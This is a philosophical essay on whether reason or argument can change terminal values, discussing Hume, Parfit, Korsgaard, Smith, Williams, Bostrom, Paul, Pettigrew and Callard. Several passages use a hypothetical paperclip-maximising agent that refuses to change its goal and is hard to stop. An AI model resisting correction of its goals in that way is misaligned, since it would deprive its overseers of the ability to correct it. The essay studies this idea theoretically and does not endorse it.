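de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best maps found in ten runs matched the two left ends and the two right ends. They matched the second and fourth squares of the new corridor with the second and third squares of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between those two. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, which seems correct.

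The result is less obvious if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would go to the fourth. That makes sense if the goal was to be one step from the right end, but not if it was to be two steps from the left. These were the same square in the old corridor, so the old utility function did not need to distinguish them.

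de Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests that an agent could have a complete utility function if its programmers specified one for a single model and had it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. That would fix the agent's response to every discovery in advance, but the programmers would have to choose the method of translation, and the original goal would not tell them which to choose.

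He adds that people face such crises too. Suppose a man wants his late grandmother's spirit to be at peace, and then a friend convinces him that there are no spirits. His old goal doesn't determine whether he should now finish the garden she planned, look after her friends or do nothing. If his sister gives him reasons to care about the garden, and he comes to want it finished for its own sake, it would be odd to say he has discovered that he wanted this all along, because his old goal fitted the other options equally well. The proof that no message can give an agent a new terminal value doesn't apply to him, because it assumes a utility function that already assigns a utility to every outcome.

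## Can reason criticise terminal values?

David Hume argued that reason cannot criticise terminal values, and most defences of that claim go back to him. His argument has a serious problem: it also implies that reason cannot criticise people who knowingly fail to take the means to their own ends. Philosophers who reject it disagree about how much reason can do beyond what Hume allowed. Some think one person could show another that a new goal is worth pursuing for its own sake, though usually only for certain goals or certain listeners.

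### Hume's two arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone cannot move people to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with somebody because he wants to pay his debts and do business, and the arithmetic would not move him if he cared about neither. Reasoning about causes shows what leads to what, but this makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume thinks the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it. He infers that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since that would take an impulse in the opposite direction, which reason cannot produce. His famous line, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", follows this argument.

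Hume's second argument is that passions, which for him include all desires, cannot conflict with reason because they do not represent anything. He thinks that to conflict with reason is to misrepresent something. A belief can do this because it represents the world, and it is false if the world is otherwise. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, cannot be true or false.

Hume allows that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. In his example, someone who longs for a piece of fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent stops longing for it once he is convinced that it doesn't. Apart from such cases, Hume thinks that someone who would rather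 see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on the finger is not being unreasonable. He thinks the same of someone who would accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so he is not recommending selfishness.

One weakness of Hume's argument is its claim that passions are not about anything. If I am angry with a neighbour for breaking my fence, my anger is about the neighbour and the fence. Hume's followers can rely on a weaker claim, that a desire may be about something without being an attempt to describe it correctly. Wanting the fence mended is then not an error just because the fence is broken.

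But the argument also needs the harder-to-defend premise that only a false belief can be contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume must deny either that this could happen or that the man is irrational. Many scholars conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, and thought that only beliefs, never choices, can be unreasonable. He does say that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good.

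Hume's argument is hard to use in defence of the claim that reason cannot criticise consistent terminal values, because it would protect inconsistent ones too. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, but none of these preferences is a false description of the world. If Hume's argument works, reason cannot criticise this person either. Anyone who thinks such a person is irrational must be using some standard other than truth, and then cannot rely on Hume to rule out further standards.

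Hume's psychology also leaves more room for persuasion than the famous line suggests. He says people mistake some calm desires for reason because they feel so little emotion when they act on them. His examples include benevolence, kindness to children and a "general appetite to good". If people have such an appetite, convincing them that a stranger's project is good might make them want it to succeed. Hume would say only that the argument needed the help of a desire they already had.

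### Deliberating about ends

Long before Hume, Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards through the means until reaching something they can do now. He adds that if we were always deliberating, we would have to go on forever.

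Aristotle is right that all deliberation has to take something for granted, but it does not follow that all deliberation takes the same end for granted. A doctor who assumes at work that she should heal her patients can ask herself at home whether to go on being a doctor. Later in the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about what contributes to a good life in general, which is a much more open question than how to cure a fever.

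People also deliberate about what their ends consist in. Suppose the doctor wants to do the best she can for a dying patient, and one treatment would give him two more months while another would give him less pain. She may know exactly what each treatment does and still have to work out what doing her best for him would be, which is not a question about causes. Similarly, someone who decides that a good life for her would include playing music can value the music for its own sake, as part of that life rather than as a means to it.

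A defender of the persuasion claim could answer that the person being persuaded always had a good life as her terminal value. But that end is so vague that it leaves nearly everything open. If a friend's reasons lead her to decide that a good life means one devoted to music instead of politics, they have changed what she pursues for its own sake in any sense that would matter to her or her friend.

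### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit invented a man whose preferences are meant to be irrational even though he makes no factual mistake. As Bostrom quotes the case, the man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. He minds pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes, but he never cares in advance about pain on a Tuesday. He would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

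Suppose that on Sunday he has to choose between an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, with a pain of 100, and a pinprick on Wednesday, with a pain of 1. The table shows how much he counts each option's pain against it.

| When he judges | Operation on Tuesday | Pinprick on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 100 | 1 |

On Sunday the man chooses the operation, though he doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that somebody else will feel it. Parfit objects that he chooses the far worse pain because it falls on a Tuesday, and the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. The man's preferences on Sunday can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so if Parfit is right, the criticism claim is false.

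The philosopher Sharon Street defended a version of the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of understanding the case. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets what he arranged. On Monday he might have himself locked into the hospital to stop himself from cancelling the operation the next morning. He is like Nora, who cared about her orchids on Monday and her roses on Tuesday. We may think him irrational because his earlier and later selves conflict, not because of anything he wants on Sunday.

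In the second case, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. He lies on the operating table, reports that it hurts as much as it would on any other day, and has no wish for it to stop. Street thinks he would be very strange but not mistaken. On her view, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so if his values are fully coherent, he has reason to act on them, however strange they are. She suspects he seems irrational because we find it hard to imagine someone who really is like this, and instead imagine a normal person acting oddly.

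Her coherent man differs slightly from Parfit's, though. If he doesn't mind the pain at all, it may not be suffering, and Parfit could agree that he has little reason to avoid it. Chappell urges a third interpretation. To separate the issues, we could imagine a man who suffers terribly every Tuesday and wants the pain to stop, but who never wishes, even then, that he had chosen the pinprick. His ranking of possible lives stays the same all week. Many of us would still think that something had gone wrong with him, but he is unlike anybody we have met, so it is hard to know how much weight this reaction deserves.

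If Parfit is right, a dentist could reason with the man. She could point out that Tuesday's pain will be just as bad and just as much his, and ask what difference the day makes. He already knew all this, but if he thought about it properly, he would start to care about his future Tuesdays for their own sake, and so would acquire a new terminal value by assessing reasons.

So far the argument concerns only the man's own pain. To get him to care about other people's pain, the dentist would have to argue that "it will happen to someone else" is as bad an excuse as "it will happen on a Tuesday". Many philosophers would reject the comparison, because the difference between two people seems to matter more than the difference between two days. Even if she succeeded, a stamp collector could not use the same argument to get the man to care about stamps.

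### Korsgaard on the duty to take the means

Defenders of the criticism claim usually accept that it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks what entitles them to say so. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she distinguishes irrationality from mistakes. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a mistake, but her action makes sense given what she believes, and nothing is wrong with her will.

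Suppose, as some followers of Hume do, that people always want to do something once they understand that it will achieve their ends. Every failure to take the means would then be like the woman's. Telling a friend that he ought to see a dentist about his tooth would only predict that he would be motivated to go if he understood how it would help him. That gives no guidance to a friend who understands this and still stays at home. Korsgaard concludes that a principle nobody can knowingly violate only describes people and does not establish what they ought to do. Donald Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) discusses the same charge using the example of a king who commands only what would have happened anyway.

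Adding another desire does not help. The man in the burning hotel might also want to be the sort of person who takes the means to his ends, but he would need to take the means to that end as well. Piper similarly argues in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that you cannot convince someone to organise her ends so as to maximise utility by telling her that doing so would maximise utility. Any considerations that justify it must be of some other kind.

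This part of Korsgaard's argument seems right, and it applies to the agents in the formal models. By definition, those agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility, so they cannot violate the rule, and calling them rational just describes their design. But if someone tells other people that it is irrational to fail to take the means to their ends, and that it is not irrational to have strange ends, they are making two claims about how those people ought to choose, and the expected-utility formula supports neither.

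Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, draws the bolder conclusion that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that to will an end is to commit oneself to achieving it, which involves seeing the end as good in some way and thinking there is a reason to pursue it. On this view, a person who fails to take the means breaks a law they gave themselves.

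There are at least two problems with this. First, people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in. A smoker may think he has no reason to have another cigarette and still set out to buy some. If he knowingly leaves his money at home, he seems irrational in the same way as someone who does this on the way to buy medicine. Second, the requirement to take the means to one's ends doesn't depend on required ends if it is only a requirement to be coherent. The man in the hotel could satisfy it either by going through the window or by giving up his intention to live. He does neither, so the requirement is one that people can break. Korsgaard can fairly ask why anyone should care about being coherent, but it isn't obvious that the answer has to be an end that everyone must share.

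According to the encyclopedia, Korsgaard's second argument is that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression divert them would not really be willing anything, and would cease to be an agent. That may be true, but it does not explain what is wrong with giving in once.

If Korsgaard's whole argument succeeded, it would count against the persuasion claim, because one could show anyone who pursues ends, from that fact alone, that certain ends are worth having. But these would be ends required of everyone, which for a Kantian are moral ends. The owner of the model railway might show his neighbour that he has to care about people who are drowning, but could not show him in this way that he has to care about the railway.

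### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tried to build a standard for terminal values out of ingredients that Hume's followers could mostly accept. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, looks back on the attempt. He asks which desires would survive "reasoned criticism", and gives several tests:

- the person's beliefs about means must be free of ignorance and error;
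- the strength of their desires for means must fit the strength of their intrinsic desires and their confidence that the means will work;
- their intrinsic desires must match how they react when they vividly imagine getting what they want;
- those desires must be suitably general and must fit together in a coherent and unified set.

Two people could pass all these tests and still want very different things. Smith thought this would make their desires arbitrary, so he added that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone whose desires survived criticism would converge on wanting it. He meant every possible agent, because agreement among actual people might be a coincidence.

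Rational people obviously differ in their tastes, so this may sound absurd. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains how Smith accommodates these differences. Smith treats a preference as part of a person's circumstances, and asks only that rational agents agree about what to do in those circumstances. For example, Smith prefers beer, but he and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar with good wine.

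Sobel's reply uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He opposes being cruel even if he comes to want to be, so his opposition is an ideal. Rational agents would fully converge only if they agreed about which preferences are tastes and had the same ideals, including personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others regard fashion as a taste.

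The paperclip agent's goal is an ideal in Gibbard's sense. The agent wants paperclips to be made even if it later comes to love stamps, which is why it refuses to change its goal. The stamp agent wants stamps to be made even if it later comes to love paperclips. Smith therefore cannot treat their goals as different circumstances, as he does with tastes for beer and wine. For the two to agree, at least one would have to give up its ideal.

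In 1994, Smith was optimistic about convergence because moral argument often produces agreement and has ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel objects that much past agreement came from factual errors, religious authority, speakers who were persuasive for the wrong reasons, and arguments addressed to people in no position to object. Much of it also arose between people who already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and even these people would be a tiny sample of all possible agents. In *Converging on values* (1999), Hubin is also pessimistic about convergence.

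Sobel also doubts that reasons require convergence. If they did, and rational agents turned out to disagree, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they liked over one that disgusted them, which is very hard to believe.

Smith now says his original approach "leads to a dead end". He imagines two excellent philosophers who each revise their own views until those views are coherent, taking full account of the other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say that one of them has reasoned badly, we need a standard that doesn't assume which desires are correct, and Smith concedes that his book did not provide one.

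Smith has since tried to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites. Smith thinks we can likewise rank agents by how well they know the world and satisfy their desires in it, and he argues that moral requirements on all reflective agents follow from this. The paperclip agent is a problem for this argument because it seems to do both very well. Smith has to show that being a good agent also requires having certain desires, and most of the dispute is likely to be about that step.

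If rational agents did converge on the same goals, an outsider could in principle lead any agent to adopt them, whatever it wanted at first, and the persuasion claim would be false. If they did not converge, then on Smith's original account nobody could show that any goal was worth pursuing, including the goals the listener already had. Lewis's result raises a difficulty for the simplest version of Smith's account, in which desires exactly match beliefs about what is good, but the account does not have to take that form.

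### Starting from what someone already cares about

Bernard Williams thought that reasons depend on a person's existing motives, but he was much less strict than Hume about how reasoning can change them. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, calls everything that can move a person their "motivational set". This includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things, and much of it may be unselfish. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead from this set to a motive for doing it.

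On Williams's view, wanting to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, though he thinks he does. A person may also have a reason without knowing it. Deliberation, as Williams describes it, includes finding means, fitting several aims into one plan, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination. People can lose a desire for something by picturing what it would really be like, perhaps with another person's encouragement, and imagination can also create new desires. He writes that we should not think of a person's motives as "statically given".

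His main example of someone without a suitable motive comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose no sound deliberation from his present motives would lead him to enlist, and his family say that there is a reason for him to do so anyway. Williams calls this an external reason, and argues against it as follows:

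1. If something is a reason, it must be possible for someone to act on it.
2. Owen has no motive to enlist now, so to act on this reason he would have to acquire one by coming to believe that it is a reason.
3. He would have to come to believe this by considering the matter correctly. Being swept away by his family's rhetoric would not count.
4. The family's claim therefore implies that Owen would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he started with.
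5. But he has to deliberate from something he cares about. If that could lead him to enlist, the reason was internal all along. If it could not, he has no way to get there.

Williams concludes that calling Owen irrational would be "bluff", but he thinks other criticisms are still open to us. We can say that someone is cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or that things would be better if they changed, and any of these may be true of a person who is not irrational.

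The fifth step is open to challenge because it assumes that one can reach a new motive correctly only by deliberating from old ones. An opponent could reply that people sometimes come to see that something matters without such deliberation, as when a listener suddenly hears what is good in music that used to bore them. The opponent then has to explain why the change would make Owen see more clearly what matters and not just give him a different taste. Williams has less to explain because he thinks that rational thought shades into inspiration and conversion, with "no fixed boundaries" between them.

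On Williams's view, whether we can show someone that another person's goal is worth pursuing depends on what they already care about. Suppose the builder asked to help with his neighbour's model railway is attached to the village and proud of good workmanship. The neighbour shows him the old photographs from which he is copying each signal box, and gets him to imagine the whole valley as it was before the line closed. The builder may come to want the railway finished for its own sake, and Williams can count this as deliberation. The paperclip agent could understand the same photographs equally well, but it has no attachment to the village or to craftsmanship that could lead it to want the railway finished for its own sake.

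Williams therefore gives little support to the persuasion claim, although people often group him with Hume. He gives a reason to doubt that we could show every rational agent, whatever it cared about, that some particular goal is worth pursuing. His argument still allows one person to persuade another, which he expects to happen and considers important for politics.

### Bostrom's separation of intelligence from rationality

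Bostrom avoids these disputes by making his thesis about intelligence, meaning only skill in pursuing goals. He notes that some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense, in which calling someone rational partly means that they respond to reasons as they should. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could be extremely intelligent either way. For example, he might find the best surgeon, negotiate a low price for surgery without anaesthetic, and foresee that he will try to escape on Tuesday morning.

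The same reply works against Korsgaard and Smith. If one of them proved that every rational agent must care about other people, the paperclip agent would be irrational, but it could be just as good at getting steel and just as hard to stop. Bostrom warns that asking whether a system's behaviour is rational or justified should not distract us from the possibility of powerful systems that fail such tests. The reply is a good one for someone trying to predict what a machine will do.

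Bostrom's argument does not support the claim that reason cannot criticise consistent terminal values. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so some consistent sets of terminal values may still be irrational. His argument requires only that a capable agent could have such values and act on them effectively.

His reply also changes what the paperclip agent can show about persuasion. If there are no reasons for terminal values beyond the ones an agent already has, the paperclip agent is rational and no argument will change its values. But if there are such reasons, it may be a capable agent that ignores them. Its stubbornness would then be no more evidence about whether arguments can persuade rational agents than a brilliant conspiracy theorist's stubbornness is about whether evidence can change rational people's minds.

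Bostrom's thesis does not support the persuasion claim even if "rational" means only "intelligent" in his sense. The claim would then be that no capable planner can ever be argued into a new terminal value. But the thesis allows great intelligence to go with almost any goal, including the goal of pursuing whatever turns out to be worth pursuing.

The change of subject matters most to people who apply the saying to themselves. An engineer may only need to know which goals a machine could have. But a woman wondering whether to care about her neighbour's cause already knows that a clever person could ignore it. She wants to know whether ignoring it would be a mistake, and she can't learn that from a prediction about capable agents.

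## Can it be rational to acquire a value one does not yet hold?

It can be rational to try to acquire a new terminal value, though philosophers disagree about what justifies doing so. In an example from Bostrom, someone decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake. When they decide, they may not care much about their future child or even like children. Bostrom distinguishes this from discovering what one already valued, because the person expects their goals to change.

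Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to have a child. She expects her values to change if she has the child and to stay the same if she doesn't, but she scores each life only by what she cares about now, such as travel and evenings with friends.

| | Ruth's score now | Her score later, if she leads that life |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 5 | 5 |
| Become a parent | 2 | 9 |

Ruth should stay childless if she judges by her present values. Gandhi reasoned the same way when he refused the murder pill, and he seems to have been right. But this reasoning seems to miss something in Ruth's case, because she would hold her later values for nearly all her years as a parent, and that life would satisfy them very well.

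Judging the choice only by the later values would be no better, since Gandhi might be delighted with the pill after taking it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to change your values completely whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy. He had spent over ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he did not know which of his values to rely on.

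### What Ruth cannot know

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that Ruth could not even fill in the table by imagining life as a parent. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change people in two ways. People learn what the experience is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and their core preferences and goals may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time.

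Ruth therefore has two problems, which Sebo and Paul treat separately in *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2019). First, she lacks good evidence about how valuable the experience will be for her. Second, if she foresees that her preferences will change, she has to decide whether to rely only on her current ones.

In a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that a childless person can't rationally decide to have a child by imagining what having their child would be like and assigning values to what they imagine. She doesn't rule out deciding rationally in another way, and suggests asking whether one wants to discover what having a child is like. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, can decide whether to find out how it tastes without guessing whether they will like it. Pettigrew objects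 that Paul's question leaves out most of what matters. He thinks one might as well choose by looking only at the moral or aesthetic value of becoming a parent.

He would treat Ruth's ignorance like any other uncertainty. Suppose that 30% of parents score parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10, and that Ruth has no reason to think she is unusual. Her expected later score is then

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

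She can calculate this without knowing what parenthood is like, because she needs to know only how much she is likely to value it.

Paul replies that someone who decided this way would be alienated from her own choice, because facts about other people would have replaced her own perspective. Pettigrew answers that Ruth uses the statistics as evidence about *her* later utilities, which is different from adopting a moral opinion because most people hold it. The philosopher Sarah Moss worries that Ruth's estimate is not knowledge, because she can't rule out belonging to some group of parents with very different scores. Pettigrew thinks a justified estimate is enough to act on, though a crude average may not be justified either.

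These replies deal fairly well with Ruth's ignorance. But even if a perfect forecast gave her the 9 in the table, she would still have to decide how much that number should count.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes that Ruth think of herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and decide on the group's behalf. She should use her present beliefs about the world, since all her selves want accurate beliefs and these are her best attempt at them. But her other selves could fairly complain if she used only her present utilities, so she should use a weighted average of all her selves' utilities.

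If we leave out her past selves and give her later self a weight of w, the scores are:

Become a parent: (1 − w) × 2 + w × 9 = 2 + 7w

Stay childless: (1 − w) × 5 + w × 5 = 5

Parenthood scores 4.8 and loses if her present self has a weight of 0.6 and her later self 0.4, but it scores 5.5 and wins if the weights are equal. The choice changes when w, the weight on her later self, passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

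The average includes only how each self scores the life Ruth would actually lead. As a parent, she might think that staying childless would have been terrible, but that judgment doesn't affect the average. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) reaches a similar conclusion. Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single, and so will wish they had chosen differently whatever they do. He argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you should do.

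Pettigrew illustrates the point with two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you then get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and you then get the chocolate. Only the second pill leaves you with the dessert you prefer, but you should clearly take the first.

So "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument for having a child. Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people towards a decision and judge the nudge by whether people approve afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that people may approve only because the decision has changed their values.

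The utilities of Ruth's two selves need a common scale, as Maya's candidate utility functions do. If the parent's 9 were worth only 4.5 on Ruth's present scale, equal weights would give parenthood a score of 3.25, and she would stay childless.

### What could fix the weights?

Pettigrew doubts that rationality fixes the weights. He examines several proposed rules, rejects nearly all of them, and says the few limits he accepts are closer to moral requirements than rational ones.

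Giving equal weight to one's past, present and future selves makes it too easy to give up one's values, though it may look fair. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for reform or train herself to approve of things as they are. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves will each score the result at 4. If she learns to approve, her past and present selves will score it at 2 and her future self at 9. The averages are 4 for campaigning and about 4.3 for learning to approve, so under equal weights she should learn to approve of the oppression. Pettigrew finds such advice monstrous, and notes that in milder cases we accuse people of having sold out.

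Pettigrew, following Parfit, suggests giving more weight to the selves with whom one has a closer connection. Selves may be connected by shared memories, beliefs or values, or because one made sacrifices for another. For example, a young woman might reasonably give some weight to her late grandmother's wish that she go to university, because her grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her. Pettigrew thinks we may honour our own past selves in the same way. Ruth's later self would have very different values from her present self, which is a reason to give that later self less weight.

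Without a rule like this, if Gandhi gave his later self any fixed weight, he should take a pill that would make him enthusiastic enough about murder. Ruth would face the same problem on a smaller scale. With w fixed at 0.1, she should have the child if she would later score parenthood above 32.

The weight w therefore has to fall fast enough as the gap between the present and later scores grows. Parenthood's average score is 2 plus w times the gap, so parenthood wins only if w times the gap is more than 3. With a gap of 7 and a weight of 0.4, the product is 2.8. If the weight halves whenever the gap doubles, the product stays at 2.8 and parenthood never wins, however much Ruth would come to love it. If the weight falls more slowly, parenthood still wins when Ruth would come to love it enough.

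Whether Ruth has a child depends on whether w is 0.4 or 0.5. Pettigrew offers her considerations to reflect on, but they don't settle which number is right, and he doesn't claim that they do. Two women with the same scores could then choose differently without either being irrational, and someone who gave her later self no weight might be rational too. If he is right, the preservation claim is too strong, because a rational person may choose to acquire new values even when doing so makes her life worse by her present ones. But his theory does not show that an agent like the paperclip maximiser, which gives no weight to what it would later want, is making a mistake.

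### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people often acquire values through long effort, and that we misunderstand this if we look only for a moment of decision. According to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the assumption that a person decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself. One of her examples is a student who has to work to stay awake in a music appreciation class.

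In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard asks why a student should take a class on classical music when she doesn't yet see the music's value. If she only wanted a good grade, she could stop listening once she had the grade. Callard answers that she has a "proleptic" reason, a provisional one that stands in for the fuller reason she hopes to have later. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with such a reason is aware that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

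Callard calls this process aspiration, but not every project that leads to new values counts. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson 2024) discusses an example from her book in which someone attends medical school for a stable career. She is not aspiring, even if she ends up caring about medicine, because she already fully understood the goal she was pursuing. Ruth would be aspiring if she had some sense of what parents see in their children and wanted to see more of it, but not if she only wanted somebody to look after her in old age.

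Aspiration gives the student a reason to trust her later self, and Ruth may have no such reason. The student takes her boredom as a sign that she is missing something, and expects to become a better judge of music. But a recruit to a cult might feel the same way about the leader's teachings. As Wolfson notes, Callard recognises the danger that an aspirant will reach the end and find nothing of value there. The student can check her progress as she goes by asking, for instance, whether she can now hear how a piece develops or is only repeating her teacher's praise.

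Wolfson objects that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to music. She respects it but takes no pleasure in it, so it is unclear why she starts. He thinks real aspirants already have some acquaintance with what they are pursuing, and that this acquaintance motivates them. If so, an ordinary but incomplete understanding of music could explain why the student takes the class, without a new kind of reason. She would also fit Williams's view that deliberation starts from existing motives. This account seems simpler, and it still allows her to begin with a faint interest and end up loving music for its own sake.

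A further question is whether anyone has persuaded her. Suppose her teacher points out that a tune from the opening returns upside down in the finale, and she listens for it and finds it beautiful. Her teacher has helped to persuade her if her love of the piece depends on what she hears in it, but repetition has conditioned her if she would have come to love any tune after hearing it forty times. One could test which happened by giving a similar class the same number of hours with dull music and an equally enthusiastic teacher. Some cases will be hard to classify, because learning to enjoy something and learning that it is enjoyable are not sharply distinct, as the classicist Myles Burnyeat observed in a passage on Aristotle that Wolfson quotes.

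### Was the real utility function there all along?

A common reply to such cases is that if you want to change your utility function, it was not your real one. On this view, Ruth has a child only if some deeper function already favours it, and that function does not change. Pettigrew accepts that something like this would be true if utilities only summarised a person's preferences between options. But he takes utilities to be real attitudes that help to explain those preferences, so we would need separate evidence that a deeper function exists.

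Bostrom suggests two things Ruth might have wanted all along. She might want to become someone who cares about another person for their own sake, or she might want certain experiences and the social role of a parent, with the change of goals as a necessary part. If she wants to become a caring person, looking after a lonely neighbour might do just as well. If she wants the role, it would not, and she might become a parent even if she expected to feel little for the child. We could ask her about such alternatives before she decides, and her answers might count against both suggestions.

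Another possibility is that Ruth has always wanted to be satisfied with her life, whatever satisfies her. This kind of explanation works well for food. Pettigrew's brother joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because he would end up eating it and he hated it. The joke works because his underlying concern is enjoying his food. But if Ruth wanted only satisfaction, she should be equally happy to take a pill that made her score her present life at 9. Many people who want children would refuse it.

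Pettigrew also describes a writer who spends years writing a novel, longs the whole time to have written it, and will stop caring once it is finished. She never has what she wants while she wants it, so a theory that counts only momentary satisfaction implies that she should not write the novel. Yet it seems rational for her to work towards something she now wants very much.

Perhaps Ruth wants to want a child. That would explain her choice, but this second-order desire may change when she becomes a parent, and then she would need a third-order desire to choose between the old second-order desire and the new one. It is also unclear why second-order desires should override first-order ones. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

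Even Pettigrew's average could be the deeper function if the weights never change. But suppose Ruth has the child, and relatives then offer to raise the child so she can take a job abroad. Her earlier self would have scored life abroad at 10, and she now scores it at 2. With equal weights, life abroad averages 6 and parenthood averages 5.5, so leaving scores higher. If she refuses, as most parents would, she isn't choosing by that fixed average.

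A defender might say instead that Ruth learns what was worth wanting all along. But if she were sure she would learn that parenthood is worth 9, consistency would require her to score it at 9 already. She scores it at 2, so either she has made a mistake or she does not regard the change as learning.

The reply becomes empty if the deeper function is just whatever function favours Ruth's choice, like the single function that fitted the banker before and after he became a monk. The preservation claim would then be true by definition, because any value that a rational agent chose to change would not count as terminal. It would also be useless for prediction, since we couldn't tell which of an agent's goals were terminal until we had seen which ones it was willing to change.

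Even good evidence that Ruth acted on a deeper value would not rule out that she gained a new terminal value. Suppose she had the child because she wanted to become someone who cares about another person, and it worked. A doctor now offers her a pill that would make her forget her daughter and love some other child just as much. The pill would serve her original aim equally well, but she refuses it because she now wants her daughter to flourish for the girl's own sake. Her old value made it rational to have the child, as Bostrom's exception for agents with preferences about their own goals allows, but her love for her daughter is still a new terminal value that she chose to acquire.

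## Do the values of people and AI systems change in response to argument?

Arguments change what people and AI systems say they value, and sometimes what they do. It is harder to show that an argument has given anyone a new terminal value, because researchers mostly measure rankings, opinions and choices, and a new belief about how to achieve existing values can change all of these.

### Showing people their own rankings

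In the 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach designed a survey in which people rank 18 terminal values, such as freedom, equality and inner harmony, by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. They also rank 18 instrumental values. Hollen's *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, one of a series of studies at Michigan State University, treats values as enduring beliefs, and defines terminal values as end states worth attaining and instrumental values as ways one ought to behave. In decision theory, the distinction usually depends instead on whether something is valued for its own sake. Honesty is an instrumental value for Rokeach even if someone cares about it for its own sake, and a person could rank freedom first among the terminal values only because free countries tend to be rich.

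Rokeach used the survey to change people's values as well as measure them. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), he told college students that by ranking freedom high and equality low, they showed that they valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He also told them that the gap between the two rankings is largest among opponents of civil rights.

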